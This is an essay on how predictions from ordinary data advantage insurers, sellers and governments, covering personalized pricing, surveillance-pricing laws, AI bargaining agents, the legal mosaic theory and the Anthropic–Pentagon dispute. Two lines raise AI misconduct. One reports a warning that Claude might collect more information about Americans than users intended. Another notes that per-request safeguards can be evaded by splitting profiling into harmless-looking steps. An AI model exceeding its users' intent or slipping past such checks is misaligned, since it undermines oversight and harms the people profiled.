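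Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez (2026) named this reversal in *Inverse selection*. In their model, a single insurer faces a customer who knows his own habits, which the insurer can't check. He may also have a vulnerability to disease that neither can observe. The insurer knows from its records how often that vulnerability accompanies good or bad habits, but the customer doesn't, so he can't work out how risky people like him are.

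### An insurer that keeps quiet

Suppose half of the customers have good habits and half have bad ones. One group will lose an average of $300 a year to illness and the other $400. The group with good habits could be the riskier one if the hidden vulnerability is common enough among its members. Customers think either group is equally likely to be the riskier one, and only the insurer knows which is. To avoid uncertainty, each customer would pay $150 more than their expected loss for full coverage.

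If everyone knew which group was riskier, the textbook problem would return. The insurer would profit most by offering a choice between full coverage for $483 and two-thirds coverage for $333. Riskier customers would choose full coverage and safer customers would choose partial coverage. The insurer would earn an average of $108 per customer. Riskier customers would come out $67 ahead, because the insurer has to price full coverage low enough to keep them from switching to the cheaper contract. Safer customers would break even.

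The insurer does better by offering everyone full coverage for $500 without revealing its predictions. Each customer then expects to lose $350, so he would pay at most $500. The insurer earns an average of $150 per customer, and customers as a group gain nothing. The safer ones pay $50 more than they would if they knew their true risk.

A law that made the insurer publish its statistics would bring back the two contracts. Customers would gain $33 on average and the insurer would lose $42. Their combined gains would fall because safer customers would again have only partial coverage. Brunnermeier and colleagues find the same effects in their general model. In that model, competition from insurers without the data works better than forced disclosure because it raises both the customers' gains and the total.

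In the general model, the link between habits and risk can take many values, and a rational customer knows how likely each one is. He won't believe that his habits reveal nothing about his risk if that is implausible on average. The insurer therefore hides the link when it falls within a range of values that average out to "habits don't matter", and reveals it otherwise. This result also assumes that the insurer can commit in advance to what it will disclose. In ongoing work, Brunnermeier and colleagues find that the insurer's gains shrink considerably without that commitment, but only if customers reason perfectly.

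If a customer believes whatever the insurer tells him about his risk, the insurer's most profitable message is close to the opposite of the truth. The insurer sells a lot of expensive coverage to people who are unlikely to need it and little to people who are likely to. The model predicts that where customers learn nothing from the contracts on offer, those with the most coverage will be the least likely to claim. This prediction still needs to be tested on real policies.

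### Drivers who let the insurer watch

Field evidence from car insurance is more favorable to prediction. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a US insurer that offered drivers a discount if they let a device record their driving. According to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), the researchers matched data on more than a million drivers with competitors' prices. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and volunteers became 30% safer while the device was recording. Their premiums fell and the insurer's profits rose.

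The insurer had some power over drivers who volunteered for monitoring, since rivals did not have their driving records. But many drivers were reluctant to sign up, so the insurer had to offer large discounts, which limited how much it could earn from the data later. When Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule that let drivers take their records to a competitor, the insurer had less reason to pay for monitoring, so fewer drivers joined and consumers were worse off.

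Good drivers who decline monitoring can end up paying more. Suppose 60 of 100 drivers cost $600 a year to insure and 40 cost $1,200, and everyone pays the average of $840. If a rival identifies 30 of the safe drivers and offers them $700, the average cost of the remaining 70 drivers rises to $943, so the 30 unidentified safe drivers pay $103 more. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes this process and argues that general-purpose AI models could spread it, because an insurer could use images or maps to distinguish risks without building its own model. Drivers who accept monitoring aren't guaranteed a discount either. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* reports that monitoring may cut premiums by 30% or 40%, or by nothing if the insurer decides that the driver is a high risk.

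In lending, better prediction can help people with little or no credit history. Suppose half of these applicants would default 5% of the time and the other half 25%, and that defaulters repay nothing. A lender who can't tell them apart needs to charge about 17.6% interest to break even. If the law caps interest at 15%, that lender turns everybody away. A lender who can identify the safer half could offer them loans at about 5.3%. In 2020 Tobias Berg and colleagues reported that simple data on customers of a German online shop, such as device type and email provider, predicted unpaid bills about as well as a credit bureau score did. The data worked about equally well for customers with and without a score. The gains may be uneven, however. Andreas Fuster and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Black and Hispanic borrowers in the United States were less likely than others to benefit from better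 models of mortgage default.

### Three buyers and their prices

Insurers and lenders mainly predict what a customer will cost them. A shop usually knows that already, so it gains more from predicting what a customer is willing to pay.

Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and three buyers value it at $10, $6 and $4. A single price of $10 earns $10 from one buyer. A price of $6 earns $12 from two buyers, and a price of $4 earns $12 from three, so the seller does equally well with either. The table compares these two prices with individual prices for each buyer, and with the prices set by a seller who can identify the $10 buyer but can't tell the other two apart.

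| | One price, $6 | One price, $4 | Individual prices, $10, $6 and $4 | Two prices, $10 and $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit | $12 | $12 | $20 | $18 |
| Gain of the buyer who values it at $10 | $4 | $6 | $0 | $0 |
| Gain of the buyer who values it at $6 | $0 | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| Gain of the buyer who values it at $4 | Doesn't buy | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Buyers' total gain | $4 | $8 | $0 | $2 |

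A seller that can predict exactly what each buyer would pay captures all the gains from trade. If it used to charge everyone $4, individual prices transfer $8 from the buyers to the seller without creating any new value. If it used to charge $6, individual prices let the third buyer get the product, though he pays all it is worth to him. With two prices, the second buyer pays $2 less than under the single price of $6 and the third can afford to buy, but buyers as a group lose because the first pays $4 more.

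Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, found a similar pattern in a field experiment at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay a monthly fee to advertise jobs. They randomly offered nearly 8,000 new employers one of ten prices between $19 and $399. They used the responses to train a model that predicted how sensitive an employer was to price from the information it entered at registration. They then tested the model's prices on other new customers.

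Dubé and Misra found that charging everyone the most profitable single price would have raised a site's profit by 55% over its usual price. Personal prices raised expected profit by a further 19%, for a total gain of 86% over the usual price. More than 60% of customers were better off with personal prices than with the best single price, but customers as a whole were worse off. Personal prices could still count as an improvement for customers if reducing inequality among them is given enough weight.

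The 60% figure compares personalized prices with the best single price, which was well above the usual $99, so some of the employers who benefited from personalization would still have paid more than before the experiment. Most of the extra profit came from market power that the site had not previously used. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarizes a ride-hailing study that also attributes most of the harm riders and drivers suffered to the platform's market power, and little of it to the use of personal data. In a market with many sellers, the buyer whom one seller charges $10 could go to another.

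### Products that look better than they are

A seller can also use predictions to decide which product to offer. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2024) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time. Some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning that their faults don't show for a while. Mobile games, for example, often let new players win early. Before AI, the platform knows no more than the user about which products are glossy. With AI, it can tell from the behavior of similar users, and the user doesn't realize this.

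Suppose a good product is worth $10 a month to a user and a bad one is worth nothing. Each product has an even chance of being good, and half of the bad ones are glossy, meaning their flaws don't show at first. The user pays $5 for a product she knows nothing about. As months pass without bad news, she grows more confident and will pay more, up to $6.67 if the gloss never fades. The platform knows that product A is glossy, and therefore bad, and that product B is not glossy, which gives B a two-thirds chance of being good.

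If gloss lasts for years, the platform prefers to sell A, because no bad news will arrive and the user will keep paying a rising price for something worthless. With B, there is a one-in-three chance that bad news ends the sales. If gloss fades within days, A soon stops selling, so the platform offers B. The user then pays $5 at first for a product worth $6.67 on average, and both sides gain. Without the platform's predictions, she would have broken even on average. The same information therefore helps or harms her depending on how long a bad product's faults stay hidden.

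A larger selection makes manipulation easier when gloss is long-lasting. If each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy, as in the example, a platform with two products has at least one glossy product 44% of the time, and a platform with twenty almost always does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding products raises the platform's profit and lowers the user's welfare.

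Their result depends on the user never becoming suspicious. If she understood what the platform knew, she could treat any surprising recommendation as a warning, and the platform could not exploit its knowledge. In Brunnermeier and colleagues' model, the insurer also gains most from customers who take its word. Neither model measures how many people are that trusting.

### What sellers are known to do

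Public evidence that sellers personalize prices is much weaker than evidence that they could. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings on "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to target prices, based on documents from six companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The six had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothing shops and travel companies. Their tools could use a shopper's location, past purchases, abandoned carts and mouse movements. Several suppliers claimed that their products raised clients' revenue by 2% to 5%, and several claimed that they raised profit margins by 1% to 4%.

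The documents show that companies buy such tools, but not how often two people see different prices for the same item because of their personal data. Some tools set prices for whole stores or groups of stores. Others choose which coupons or products a shopper sees, which can change what she spends without changing any price. Some suppliers disputed that their tools set individual prices. The staff's most striking examples were hypothetical, including one in which a store's app shows a new parent the more expensive baby thermometers first.

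In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson criticized the FTC for publishing hypothetical cases before completing the study, though he expected the finished work to be valuable. He became chair within days, and Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025) reports that he closed the request for public comments less than a week after it opened. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies in air travel, retail, ride-sharing and food delivery, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. These companies charge the prices themselves, so their answers could fill the gap that the suppliers' documents left.

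The best-documented cases involve pricing by location, which takes far less prediction than pricing by personal profile. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by California prosecutors, who alleged that its customers saw lower prices in the parking lot than inside the store. In 2025, a San Francisco news outlet found that hotel booking sites showed higher prices for the same New York rooms when the browser appeared to be in San Francisco rather than Phoenix. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Smalley also reports that Kroger, a grocery chain that collects detailed data on its shoppers, denies using the data to set prices.

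### Labels and bans

Lawmakers have already acted without better evidence. Since November 2025, New York State has required most businesses that set prices with algorithms using personal data to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation, a trade group, had challenged the law as a violation of free speech, but a federal judge dismissed its case.

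The notice wouldn't tell buyers what others paid, which is a weakness. In the example with individual prices, the buyer who pays $10 and the buyer who pays $4 would see the same words. The notice might still make people more careful, and in the models of inverse selection and manipulation, careful customers are harder to exploit. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that teaching consumers how firms use data may protect them better than making the data public.

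In 2026 lawmakers shifted from disclosure to bans. New Jersey adopted a ban in July that covers personal data collected online and data from sensors and cameras in stores (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026). The state also imposed a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, which can change prices instantly (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). Connecticut and Maryland have similar bans, according to Smalley. Seattle followed in October, and on November 12 the New York City Council passed a ban by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. New York's state legislature had passed its own ban in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November.

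New York City's bill exempts genuine and transparent discounts, such as loyalty programs and reductions for students. Most shoppers would want to keep those, but sellers can also use discounts to charge personal prices. The seller in the example could set a list price of $10 and send the other two buyers coupons for $4 and $6. The buyers would then pay the same as under individual prices. The bill's effect will depend largely on whether regulators treat a coupon that an algorithm sends to one person as a genuine discount.

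### When AI agents do the bargaining

A customer could respond by sending an AI agent to negotiate, but the seller may have a better one. In December 2025, Anthropic tested this in a market where 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, could buy and sell personal belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed the employees, then traded for them without further instructions. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

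In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. The median price was $12, and for the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so they did not offset the disadvantage of having the weaker model.

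The losing side mostly did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic also had them rank the results of all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if they had all picked between the two at random. These people could compare both outcomes, which an ordinary customer can't do. The sums were small, though, and the participants were colleagues in a friendly market. Anthropic also sells both models and has an interest in showing that the stronger one is worth more.

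Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested a more commercial setting in which nine older models negotiated the prices of cars, electronics and houses. Only the seller's agent was given the wholesale cost. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when the weakest model was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by 14.9 points when the weakest model was the buyer. On a $30,000 car, those differences would be about $780 and $4,470. A shopper who paid for a better agent might therefore gain little against a strong seller.

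Telling a buyer agent how much it can spend could also raise the price the buyer pays. Agents with larger budgets settled more readily and won smaller discounts, although Zhu and colleagues had told them to get the lowest possible price. An agent that bargains less hard when it has more money gives the seller part of the extra revenue that personalized pricing would bring, even if it never reveals the budget.

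Newer models may make the worst mistakes less often. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between companies in a supply chain. One party accepted a loss in 22.4% of the deals agreed by the weakest group of models, 0.6% of those agreed by the middle group, and none of those agreed by the most advanced. But a flagship model that avoids losses could still get a poor share of the profit. Some model families consistently favored sellers and others buyers. Model size isn't a reliable guide either, since the small GPT-4.1-nano often captured the entire gain as the seller in the simulated house sales of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025). A customer would find it hard to know which agent to trust without testing several on the same purchase.

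Agents could also weaken the sellers' advantage. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that inequality may deepen if some people have better agents than others, but argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. An agent that checked a hotel's price from several locations, as the San Francisco reporter did by hand, could expose a markup in seconds. Sellers might respond by blocking such agents or showing them different prices.

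## What changes when a government combines the data?

A customer who distrusts a shop can usually go to another, but few people can easily leave their government, which can fine, arrest or deport them. A government may also have all three sources of advantage at once, because it can demand or buy data, pay for the analysis, and act on the result. US law uses the name "mosaic theory" for two different ideas. In secrecy law, it lets agencies withhold individually harmless records because an adversary could combine them with others. In search-and-seizure law, it treats prolonged tracking as a search even if each observation on its own is not one.

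### Why harmless records can stay secret

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 and later planned a book about it, so the government went to court to enforce the secrecy agreement he had signed. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), Chief Judge Haynsworth allowed the CIA to read his work before publication and block classified information. He thought courts should not review whether the CIA had classified something correctly, because a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone who knows the context. Judge Craven, also on the panel, would have given the government the benefit of the doubt but would not have ruled out review.

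The word "mosaic" appeared in 1978 in *Halkin v. Helms*, a lawsuit by opponents of the Vietnam War who believed the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their messages. The appeals court let the agency refuse to confirm or deny the interception because modern intelligence work was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger spying. The theory kept people from learning whether the government had collected data on them.

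Agencies mostly use the theory to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, except for classified information and some other kinds. The FBI's director, William Webster, published an article on the theory in 1982, according to an appeals opinion by Senior Circuit Judge Williams. The article described a test called "Operation Mosaic", involving harmless-looking information the bureau had released under the act. The government has invoked the theory more often since the September 11, 2001 attacks, according to Just Security.

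The mosaic theory describes intelligence work well, as the Strava workouts at US bases illustrate. David Pozen, then a law student, accepted this in a 2005 note in the *Yale Law Journal* but criticized how agencies and courts applied the theory. In his abstract, reprinted in freegovinfo.info's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he calls some of these applications "unfalsifiable" and open to abuse.

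To disprove a mosaic claim, a person requesting a record would have to show that no adversary has other information that would make the record dangerous. Nobody outside the agency can do that, and the agency often can't prove the opposite. The argument also has no natural limit, since almost any record could matter when combined with something else. Pozen gave two examples in WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, a 2005 radio interview. In *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings without considering each one, and the court accepted this while admitting that it could not see the mosaic. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked for statistics on how often the FBI used a power to search without immediately telling the target. The court examined the government's claim for itself, found it weak and ordered the statistics released.

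Pozen said *Gerstein* was the only case under the act that the government had lost after invoking the theory. He added that the government wins most national security cases anyway, so this record doesn't show how much the theory helped. He thought courts should defer to agencies on plausible threats but still test the argument.

AI makes mosaic claims more plausible, because an adversary no longer needs a large staff to combine thousands of released documents. It could also make some of them testable. An agency could give an AI analyst everything already public, with and without the disputed record, and show a judge whether the record changed the conclusions. The test would not account for what an adversary knows from secret sources, but it would give the court evidence about the public part of the mosaic, for which it now has only the agency's word.

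### From a month of driving to two hours of phone data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant for a search. Courts traditionally considered each police action separately. Following a car on a public road is not a search, because anyone could do it. In 2010 a federal appeals court departed from this approach in *United States v. Maynard*. Police had used a GPS device to track the car of Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner suspected of dealing drugs. The judges reasoned that a stranger might see any one of his trips, but nobody would see all of them, and that a month of trips can reveal a person's religion, medical treatment or love affairs. They cited the mosaic theory, which the government had used in secrecy cases.

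Three Supreme Court decisions followed, and the amount of data involved became smaller.

| Case | What police obtained | Period at issue | Why it was a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maynard* (2010, appeals court) | GPS positions of a car | 28 days | The whole pattern reveals more than each trip |
| *Jones* (2012, the same investigation) | The same | 28 days | Police physically attached the device to the car |
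| *Carpenter* (2018) | A phone company's records of the cell sites a phone used | 7 days | The records trace nearly all of a person's movements |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | A phone's location history, stored by Google | 2 hours | People reasonably expect their phone's location to stay private |

The majority in *Jones* avoided the mosaic theory, but five justices expressed concern in separate opinions about long-term tracking itself. In *Carpenter*, police had obtained 127 days of records. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search and did not decide whether a shorter period would be.

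*Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026, dealt with a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to list the phones that were near a given place at a given time. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's data on phones within 150 meters during the hour around the robbery. Google first provided locations without names. Police narrowed the list, looked at two hours of movements for the remaining phones, and then obtained three users' names. One of them was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area afterward.

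The government argued that so little data could not amount to a search. The Court disagreed, holding that where the Fourth Amendment applies, the amount of information the police obtain doesn't matter. It also noted that Google's records were more precise than those in *Carpenter*, with about 720 readings a day compared with 101. According to Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, the vote was 6 to 3, and police can still get location histories with a valid warrant.

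### How much data is too much?

The main objection to the mosaic theory in search-and-seizure law is that courts can't say how much surveillance amounts to a search. In *Jones*, Justice Antonin Scalia complained that nobody had explained why four weeks of tracking was "surely" too long. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2012 that judges would also have to decide which kinds of surveillance to count together and whether a pause in the tracking restarts the count. An officer could act lawfully every day for a week and learn a year later that the week's surveillance as a whole was a search.

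The earlier arithmetic for weak clues supports this objection because it has no point at which a harmless collection suddenly becomes a revealing one. The threshold would also depend on the software, since a better program can infer more from the same records. Defenders can reply that courts set somewhat arbitrary limits elsewhere. For example, the Supreme Court has ruled that a person arrested without a warrant should generally see a judge within 48 hours.

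*Chatrie* removes the problem for phone locations by protecting even a small amount of location data, but the problem remains for other records. The Court repeated a distinction from *Carpenter* between location records and less revealing ones, such as bank records and the telephone numbers a person dials, which police can generally obtain without a warrant. Yet the MetaPhone researchers inferred a heart condition from the numbers a volunteer had called, and an AI analyst can often reach sensitive conclusions from the less protected types of data. A police program that read only public posts might never carry out a search in the legal sense, however complete its profiles became.

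### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Under *Chatrie*, police conduct a search when they demand a phone's location history from Google, but the case did not involve a purchase. Several federal agencies have admitted buying personal data from brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in January 2021 that it did not interpret *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy data for intelligence purposes. It had searched purchased location data from US phones under five separate permissions in two and a half years. In 2023 the FBI's then-director, Christopher Wray, told senators that the bureau had once bought location data derived from online advertising but no longer did. The NSA's director wrote in December 2023 that the agency bought records of internet connections, including some entirely within the United States, but not location data from phones known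 to be in the country.

In a report that the Director of National Intelligence released in 2023, the intelligence agencies' own advisers warned that commercial data now covered nearly everyone and included sensitive facts that the government could once get only by targeting a particular person, if at all. They recommended that the agencies catalog the data they buy.

Some government purchases of location data have had specific consequences, while others have had little effect. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of the US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without following privacy rules, and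 that one customs official had used it to track coworkers. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, subscribed to a location database in 2017 and 2018 but let the subscription lapse because they had not found any of their suspects in it.

The government defends buying the data by arguing that anyone can buy them. When the House of Representatives debated a ban in 2024, the Biden administration objected that it would leave foreign adversaries and private companies free to buy the same records. Under the ban, for instance, the Catholic news site that exposed a church official could still have bought his phone's locations, but an agency investigating a kidnapping could not. Opponents reply that a news site can't arrest anyone, and that the warrant requirement means little if an agency can pay to avoid it. They can now also cite *Chatrie*, in which the Court based its decision on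 what people expect of their location data and rejected the claim that they lose protection by sharing it with Google. But the Court also compared the data to a private journal, and that comparison fits a location history that users consult themselves better than it fits records that an app sells to advertisers.

When Laperruque wrote in March 2026, no independent court had reviewed the legality of these purchases, and the executive branch had not published its full legal reasoning. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required agencies to get a court order to buy any data that they would need a court order to demand. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the government could still legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements without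 a warrant as of February 2026.

### The dispute over lawful uses

Amodei made that point in a public dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) sets out these undisputed facts.

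On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, described the mosaic effect almost exactly. He wrote that the government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, and that AI can turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. In his view, such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up. He refused to take part in it, but supported using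 AI for lawful foreign intelligence and said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

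The department denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)", according to the radio station WFMD. If all mass surveillance is illegal, a clause against it should not restrict the department any further. Laperruque infers from the department's resistance to the clause that it considers some forms legal. That is plausible, but the department may also have objected to a supplier restricting it at all. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, which would be a serious drawback in combat.

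The two sides may also have meant different things by "surveillance". According to Laperruque, the government has long held that the word covers collecting data but not searching what it already has. An official who takes that view could sincerely deny conducting surveillance while using AI to analyze purchased records.

The strongest argument for the department is that Congress and the courts should decide, because they answer to the public or the Constitution in ways that a company does not. A company could also impose limits that most people would dislike. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product. Anthropic answered that the department could choose another supplier,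 and Amodei offered to help with the change. The company also argued that it knew its models' limits, and it warned the department in an email that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the day after the ban on Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI initially relied on existing law and a ban on "unconstrained monitoring" to prevent mass surveillance. On March 2 the company added a clause barring intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department agreed that this clause prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through the purchase or use of commercial personal data. Its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new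 agreement to use OpenAI's services.

These terms address purchased data directly, which the first version did not. Laperruque, whose employer supported Anthropic in court, thinks the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave gaps. Agencies usually describe the American data in a bulk purchase as incidental. If 1% of the prayer app's users were American, the military would have obtained the locations of nearly a million Americans without targeting any of them. The clause mentions the "use" of commercial data, which seems to cover analysis as well as buying, but Laperruque points out that the contract's key terms remain undefined.

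OpenAI may be better able to detect violations than Anthropic was. Its models run on cloud servers where it operates its own safeguards, and its engineers with security clearances work with the department. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, because it could not see the department's prompts or alter a model after delivering it. But safeguards that check one request at a time would face a version of the mosaic problem, since a user can split profiling into the harmless-looking steps that Lermen and colleagues described.

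### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes to label it a supply chain risk. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law she considered defines a supply chain risk as a danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government justified the label only with a four-page memo, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. A day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

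On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the second statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court found "ample support" for the designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

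Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both lawsuits are about how the government treated a supplier, so neither is likely to settle whether the government may use AI to combine purchased data on Americans.

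### What agencies have done and what AI makes possible

US agencies have bought data on Americans in bulk, and at least one official has misused it. Agencies have also used Claude for intelligence analysis, according to Amodei. There is no public evidence that an agency has used a large language model to build profiles of Americans from purchased data on a large scale. Anthropic did not accuse the department of doing so, and Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, the two restrictions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Because agencies can keep their work secret, the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a retailer, but secrecy doesn't prove that any agency has built such profiles.

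Cost would no longer prevent a government from profiling every adult. At the $3 per profile that Chen and colleagues reported, profiling 260 million American adults would cost about $800 million, roughly a thousandth of annual US military spending. The actual cost could differ, because the people profiled in that study had unusually large public records, and a government would also have data that no web search can find.

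These profiles would be poor at finding rare threats. Suppose 1,000 of the 260 million adults are planning an attack, and a program correctly classifies 99% of the planners and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 990 planners and 2.6 million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 2,600 would be a planner. The profiles would be far better for tasks that don't require predicting rare behavior, such as listing the phones that regularly visit a mosque or were at a protest, or assembling a file on a critic the government already knows by name.

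Mistakes would also be hard to correct. A driver who gets a bad price from one insurer can compare it with another's, but a person wrongly flagged by a government program may notice only extra questioning at an airport or a visa refusal. If she asks for the records behind the decision, the agency can reply that each one is harmless alone but would help an adversary who combined it with other information.

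## Is an advantage built from lawful facts unfair?

A person can obey every rule and still take unfair advantage of someone. Economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about when it is unfair to use inferences from ordinary data, as two cases illustrate. In one, a hedge fund buys satellite counts of the cars outside a retailer's stores and shorts the retailer's shares before a bad earnings report. In the other, a shop infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant.

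Satellites counted the cars in Target's parking lots, and Target analyzed its own customers. In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported that its analysts had learned to recognize pregnant customers. Using data on women who had signed up for the company's baby registry, they found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and some supplements, that together indicated pregnancy. They scored other customers on the same purchases, and Target sent coupons for baby products to those who were likely pregnant. Some women reacted badly, so the company began printing the baby offers next to unrelated ones, such as lawn mowers, to make the selection look random.

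### Paying for knowledge

Much of the debate about silence in bargaining goes back to an 1815 sale of tobacco in New Orleans. That February, a merchant named Hector Organ learned that the United States and Britain had signed a peace treaty, which meant the British blockade holding down the price of tobacco would soon end. He bought a large quantity from the firm of Laidlaw before the news spread. When the seller asked whether he knew of anything that might affect the price, Organ kept quiet. The price soon rose by 30% to 50%. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Organ did not have to share what he knew, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether he had actively misled the seller.

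The best-known defense of this rule comes from Kronman (1978), in *Error, deber de revelar información y derecho de contratos*, the Spanish translation of an American law article. Kronman regards the right to stay silent as a kind of property right. Finding things out costs money, and a buyer who had to share a discovery before trading on it could not earn that money back, so fewer people would look. This reasoning applies only to knowledge that someone deliberately sought. A person who learns something by chance would have learned it anyway, so a duty to disclose it discourages nobody. Kronman uses this distinction to explain why courts sometimes require disclosure. For example, if a bidder makes an obvious mistake in adding up a price and the other party notices, the bidder can usually withdraw, because noticing the mistake took no research.

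American securities law does not fully follow the distinction. Ayres and Choi, in *Internalizing Outsider Trading*, mention Barry Switzer, a college football coach who overheard a conversation about a company and traded on it. He had done nothing to earn the information, but he owed nobody a duty, so he kept his profit.

The car counts easily pass Kronman's test. A vendor had to buy images and write software, funds had to pay the vendor, and none of them would have done so without a prospect of profit. Other scholars have defended traders who did much less to earn their advantage. In 1966 Henry Manne argued that company insiders should be free to trade on their secrets because, as Bullard (2016) summarizes the argument, their trades would bring the information into share prices sooner and so move capital faster to where it is most useful. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel treated inside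 information as property that a company could allocate by contract, perhaps as part of its managers' pay. Macey (2023) calls Fischel's approach "Coasean", after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people will reach an efficient arrangement if bargaining costs are low. If these arguments justify trading by managers, they provide a stronger defense of a fund that paid for its own research.

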